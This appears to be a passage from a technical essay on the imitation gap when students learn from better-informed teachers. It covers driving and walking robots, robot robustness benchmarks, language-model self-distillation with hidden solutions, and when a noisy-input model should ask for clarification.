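An auxiliary model that sees only what the student sees learns purely by imitating the teacher. The weight $w$ is high where this model can reproduce the teacher's action and falls as the KL divergence between the model and the teacher grows. Across thirteen tasks, including navigation in simulated homes, Weihs and colleagues report better results with this method than with imitation alone, rewards alone or fixed combinations of the two.

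The simplest form of this weight works better in the corridor than in the fog. In the corridor, both directions are equally likely, so the divergence is 0.69 whichever way the teacher goes. In the fog, the auxiliary model assigns a 95% probability to keeping speed. The divergence is 3.0 when there is a pedestrian but only 0.05 when the road is empty, so in 19 of 20 foggy scenes the student would still mostly learn to keep its speed. Weihs and colleagues also describe a version that uses the largest divergence among all situations that look alike to the student, which would be 3.0 in every foggy scene.

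### A driving teacher with a map, and a walking robot that works out what it can't see

Robots have nevertheless learned a great deal from better-informed teachers. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a car in the CARLA driving simulator in two stages. First, a teacher learned to drive from an exact overhead map showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians in a 64-by-64-metre square. Then a student learned from the teacher to drive with one forward-facing camera. Both predicted points for the car to steer towards, and the student was trained to minimise the absolute difference between its points and the teacher's. The student's images sometimes had added blur, noise or missing pixels, while the teacher's map stayed exact.

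The student was the first to complete every route in the original CARLA benchmark, although that benchmark doesn't count collisions or running red lights as failures. On a stricter benchmark that penalises collisions, it beat the previous best by 18 percentage points in dense traffic.

Splitting the training in two improved the amount and quality of the teaching, but it didn't give the student any more information. A student that copied the original demonstrations directly would have faced the same imitation gap, because they came from an autopilot that could read the simulator's internal state. The teacher could learn to act without also having to learn to see. Once trained, it could supply an action for the student to copy in any situation the student got into, including those caused by the student's own mistakes, and for every command at once (turn left, turn right, go straight or follow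 the lane).

Copying worked because a camera shows most of what matters on the map in ordinary daylight and rain, so the first premise was mostly false. But the map also shows a pedestrian hidden from the camera behind a parked van, and there the student would face the same problem as in fog. If it were trained with a loss on absolute differences, it would tend to drive on, because that is what the teacher does more than half the time.

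Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation, dealt with information that no camera shows. A four-legged robot walks differently on ice than on concrete, or with a load on its back, but it can't directly sense friction or weight. In simulation, they trained a walking program by reinforcement learning and gave it a short list of numbers $z$ that summarised these hidden properties. A second network then learned to estimate $z$ from the robot's recent movements and commands by minimising

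$$\|\hat z-z\|^2.$$

If the robot pushes off with a leg and moves less than it should, the ground is probably slippery. The student learns to estimate friction from how the robot moves, instead of copying the movements of a teacher that was given the friction in advance. The student updates this estimate as the robot walks, and the real robot needed no further training.

This works because the robot can infer the hidden information from its recent observations. RESBev relies on the same fact when it predicts the current road map from the previous moment. But half a second of foggy observations can't reveal a pedestrian who has been hidden in the fog the whole time. The best estimate would then be an average, "5% of a pedestrian", and a driving program trained on exact values would not have learned how to respond to it. Inferring the hidden information therefore closes the imitation gap only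 to the extent that the robot's observations reveal that information.

### How current robot models cope with damaged inputs

Many robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance, one at a time and at three strengths, for 13,200 disturbed attempts per model. Success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them.

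The table gives disturbed success as a share of each model's undisturbed success, averaged over the seven models:

| Disturbance | Share of success kept | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the picture covered | 32.7% | 22.8–44.2% |
| Noise in the measured position of the robot's hand | 39.1% | 29.3–50.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3–68.6% |
| Delayed movements | 47.7% | 42.3–58.8% |
| Irrelevant clauses added to the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4–71.7% |
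| Unrelated objects in the scene | 78.0% | not given |

Occlusion, which covered 10%, 20% or 40% of the picture, was the worst disturbance on average and hurt every model badly. Blur removes less information, and its effect varied greatly between models. Some models can evidently handle it, so better training might help the others.

Losing information does much less harm when another input supplies it. At the strongest setting, where the seven models received no readings of the robot's joints and hand, three kept 7% or less of their success. The other four did about as well as when only a tenth of the readings were missing. These four may rely on the camera, which also shows the arm.

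The overall losses may exaggerate the harm that the disturbances did. Even unrelated objects, the mildest disturbance on average, reduced success by more than a fifth. One model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its successes under motion blur, whether the blur was 5, 9 or 15 pixels wide. If the blur alone caused that loss, tripling its width would probably have made the loss worse. Something common to all the disturbed attempts could be responsible, and running the same software with every disturbance set to zero would reveal it. Occlusion would remain the most harmful disturbance either way.

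*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models understand what a robot's camera shows, a step that comes before movement. Its questions, about 7,200 in total, use pictures made difficult by material, viewpoint, lighting or the arrangement of objects, with glass cups, glare or cluttered tables, for example. The best of 16 models scored 58.1%, GPT-5.5 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 44.8%.

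Those scores reflect the difficulty of both the pictures and the questions. On one subset, Wu and colleagues asked the same question about a scene before and after editing it, which gives a better measure of the damage. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL family, from 53.5% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5 and from 64.3% to 40.1% for Qwen3.6. Two other families lost less than a percentage point, but they had scored only 10% to 12% on the original pictures.

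Wu and colleagues also tried repairing pictures before the model answered. A program identified the problem and had an image editor correct it, for example by brightening or cropping the picture. This raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3-VL from 43.2% to 49.0%. An editor can brighten a dark corner, but it can only guess what is behind a box. Neither benchmark involved training with a clean teacher. By the argument above, such a teacher should help with blur and poor light, but much less when something covers the object the robot needs.

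### Language models whose teacher has read the solution

The same problem appeared in mathematics in 2026, when researchers began to train language models with on-policy self-distillation. The student writes a solution, and the teacher, a copy of the same model with a worked solution in its prompt, scores each token. Robert and Qader count more than two hundred works on this method. Early results matched reinforcement learning with far fewer generated tokens, but in later ones accuracy fell as training continued and the models' reasoning became less varied.

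In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that a trained model referred to a solution it had never received. Midway through a calculation, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, which contradicted its own result, and started rechecking its work. Such references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

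Their explanation starts from the fixed part of the loss, which the student can't remove. On average, this part doesn't affect training, but each example still pulls the student towards one particular solution. In the fog, a perfect averaged student gives keeping speed a probability of 95%. An example with an empty road pulls that figure up by 0.05, and one with a pedestrian pulls it down by 0.95. These pulls cancel on average ($0.95\times0.05=0.05\times0.95$), but Yang, Qin and colleagues argue that the individual updates accumulate until the model memorises which solution goes with which problem.

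That can't be the full explanation, because ordinary training on correct labels also pushes a model in conflicting directions when the answer is uncertain. The student's use of the phrase "reference solution" also has a simpler explanation. The teacher had a reference solution for every problem, so mentioning one is part of its average behaviour, and a student that copies it accurately will do the same. In noisy perception, the equivalent would be a student that writes "as the sign clearly shows" about an unclear picture.

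A model that has the answer also has little need to check its work. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) cites work by Kaur and colleagues in which this kind of training made reasoning models worse by suppressing verification and self-correction, and work by Kim and colleagues in which it suppressed expressions of uncertainty. The fourth premise applies here too, with checking one's work in place of slowing down.

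Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested that explanation and found only partial support. The teacher did lower the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check", but it did so both when the student wrote short answers, where training helped, and long chains of reasoning, where training did harm. Relaxing the loss on these words hardly changed how often the student used them. So the pressure against self-checking exists, but it hasn't been shown to cause the decline.

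#### Gains that don't depend on the solution

Zhang, Chow and colleagues also measured how much the hidden solution contributes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on short answers, with a teacher that reasoned at length. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the teacher had no solution, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, 2.4 with only the right answer and 3.1 with a polished solution. Even the polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of hint tested.

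Shrestha and Tessier found that self-distillation improved Qwen3-8B more when the teacher had the solution to another problem than when it had the correct solution. The model averaged 35.6% on four mathematics tests before self-distillation, 59.5% after training with the correct solution, and 67.6% after training with the other problem's solution. These tests are small, and Robert and Qader warn that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models. Still, an improvement after self-distillation is clearly poor evidence that the student has learned what the teacher knew.

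That warning applies to noisy perception too. Most of EchoDistill's improvement remained when the recordings were replaced with silence. Giving the teacher the clean version of a *different* recording during training would show how much of such a gain depends on the clean input.

### Repairs, and what they would mean for noisy inputs

To find where the teacher outperforms the student, Hossain and colleagues cut off a small model's attempts partway and had the teacher or the student finish them. When the original attempt had failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%, compared with 99% and 95% when it had succeeded. About 70% of the training attempts never reached a correct answer, so ordinary self-distillation does most of its teaching where the student is least able to follow the teacher.

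Their method, OASIS, trains only on attempts with a correct final answer. It improved three sizes of Qwen3 by 3.2 to 3.8 points, while the gain from the ordinary method shrank from 3.05 points on the smallest to 0.14 on the largest. OASIS has to generate eight attempts per problem to find good ones. EchoDistill's correctness gate is similar, but a correct answer there is weaker evidence of a good attempt. Guessing rarely solves a competition problem, but a model that can't hear a recording will still guess a quarter of four-option questions correctly.

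Partial hints bring the teacher's view closer to the student's. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, used one teacher that had read the first half of the solution and another that had read all of it. The training target starts from the first and moves part of the way towards the second:

$$\log q_\lambda=\log q_{\text{half}}+\lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}}-\log q_{\text{half}})-C,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If only two tokens are possible and the teachers give one of them 50% and 90%, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives it 75%. This scored 2.3 points higher than copying the full-solution teacher and reduced leaked information by 21.7%. For a student that hears speech at -10 dB, the obvious counterpart is a teacher that hears it at 0 dB. The corridor experiments also favour a teacher with a closer view, but a teacher that hears less will make more mistakes of its own.

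Another approach gives less weight to targets that depend on what the teacher happens to have read. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSD*, scored each token with several copies of the teacher, each with a different solved example in its prompt, and used the weight

$$w_t=\max\Big(\frac{1}{1+\gamma\hat\delta_t},\,0.01\Big),$$

where $\hat\delta_t$ measures how much the copies disagree and $\gamma$ sets how strongly disagreement counts. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 67.9% to 72.2%, but a teacher that was a moving average of the student's past weights reached 72.5% without this weighting. In fog, the copies would have to see different scenes that could lie behind the same fog. Copies that all saw the same clear road would agree to keep their speed.

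Yang, Qin and colleagues use the correctness of an answer to set the direction of learning. Training makes every token in a correct answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely, and the informed teacher affects only the size of each change. On five tests of reasoning about pictures and text, this raised the average score by 4.69 points over the untrained model, and accuracy didn't decline as it did with the ordinary method. This fix best suits the car in fog, because a reward for arriving safely can favour slowing down even though the teacher never does it. But the reward can only reinforce slowing down if the student tries it at least occasionally.

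How closely the mathematics results apply depends on what the damage hides. In mathematics, the student can't see the solution, but a better student could work it out from the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that the teacher's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 points to 17 when the model grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. No amount of reasoning will reveal a pedestrian in thick fog, so there the gap would remain. With light noise, the student can recover nearly everything in the clean input, so the teacher has hardly any private knowledge to leak. The problems seen in mathematics are therefore most likely under heavy damage. Training on damaged pictures with NOPD made one model's answers much shorter. The model may just be more concise, or it may be checking its work less, and we can't tell which from scores on clean pictures.

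### Saying "I can't see" and asking again

If a running tap drowns out part of "set a timer for fifteen minutes", the right response may be to ask "fifteen or fifty?". A teacher with the clean recording just sets the timer. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the general point that a fully informed expert never demonstrates exploratory behaviour, so a student can't learn it by imitation. Clean-to-noisy training may even remove such behaviour. If the original model sometimes asked people to repeat themselves, it will learn to do so less often, because the teacher gives that reply a near-zero probability.

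The student's probabilities can still reveal its doubt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, asking again earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-k(1-p)$ on average, so the system should answer only if

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

When the penalty for a mistake is nine times the reward for a right answer, the confidence threshold is 90%. The rule fails if the student is overconfident, as students trained with reverse KL can be.

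The same formula shows why the usual training reward doesn't teach a model to ask. EchoDistill gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $k$ is zero and any guess is at least as good as asking. With a penalty for wrong answers, asking would sometimes be better than guessing. The Bayesian method is similar in that developers state in advance how large they believe the downside of exploring is, so that the system can balance exploring against copying the expert.

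Training a model directly to decline can also work. For silence and very heavy noise, AnchorPrompt replaced the clean teacher's answer with a reply saying that the model cannot tell, and Qwen2.5-Omni learned to decline most such questions. A developer could choose those training examples using the audio encoder's output, the signal used in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, instead of a fixed noise level.

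There is less evidence for images. *When Safety Overrides Vision* measures refusals on heavily blurred images, but refusing a dangerous request is different from reporting that an image is unreadable.

A teacher that sees clean inputs could still help decide when a student should ask for clarification. If the student's answers to a noisy recording keep disagreeing with a correct answer to the clean one, "please say that again" is a better training target than the correct answer. The developer would have to do this after the student has learned to handle noise as well as it can. Otherwise, the student would learn to ask for repeats of recordings it could have learned to understand.

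Robot tests would also need different scoring. One of LIBERO-MOR's disturbances removes most of the instruction's descriptive words, so "put the white mug on the left plate" can become "put the mug on the plate" in a room with two mugs and two plates. The robot succeeds only if it happens to carry out the original instruction, so a robot that stops to ask which mug scores the same as one that picks up the wrong mug. RoboStressBench likewise requires an answer in a fixed format to every question.
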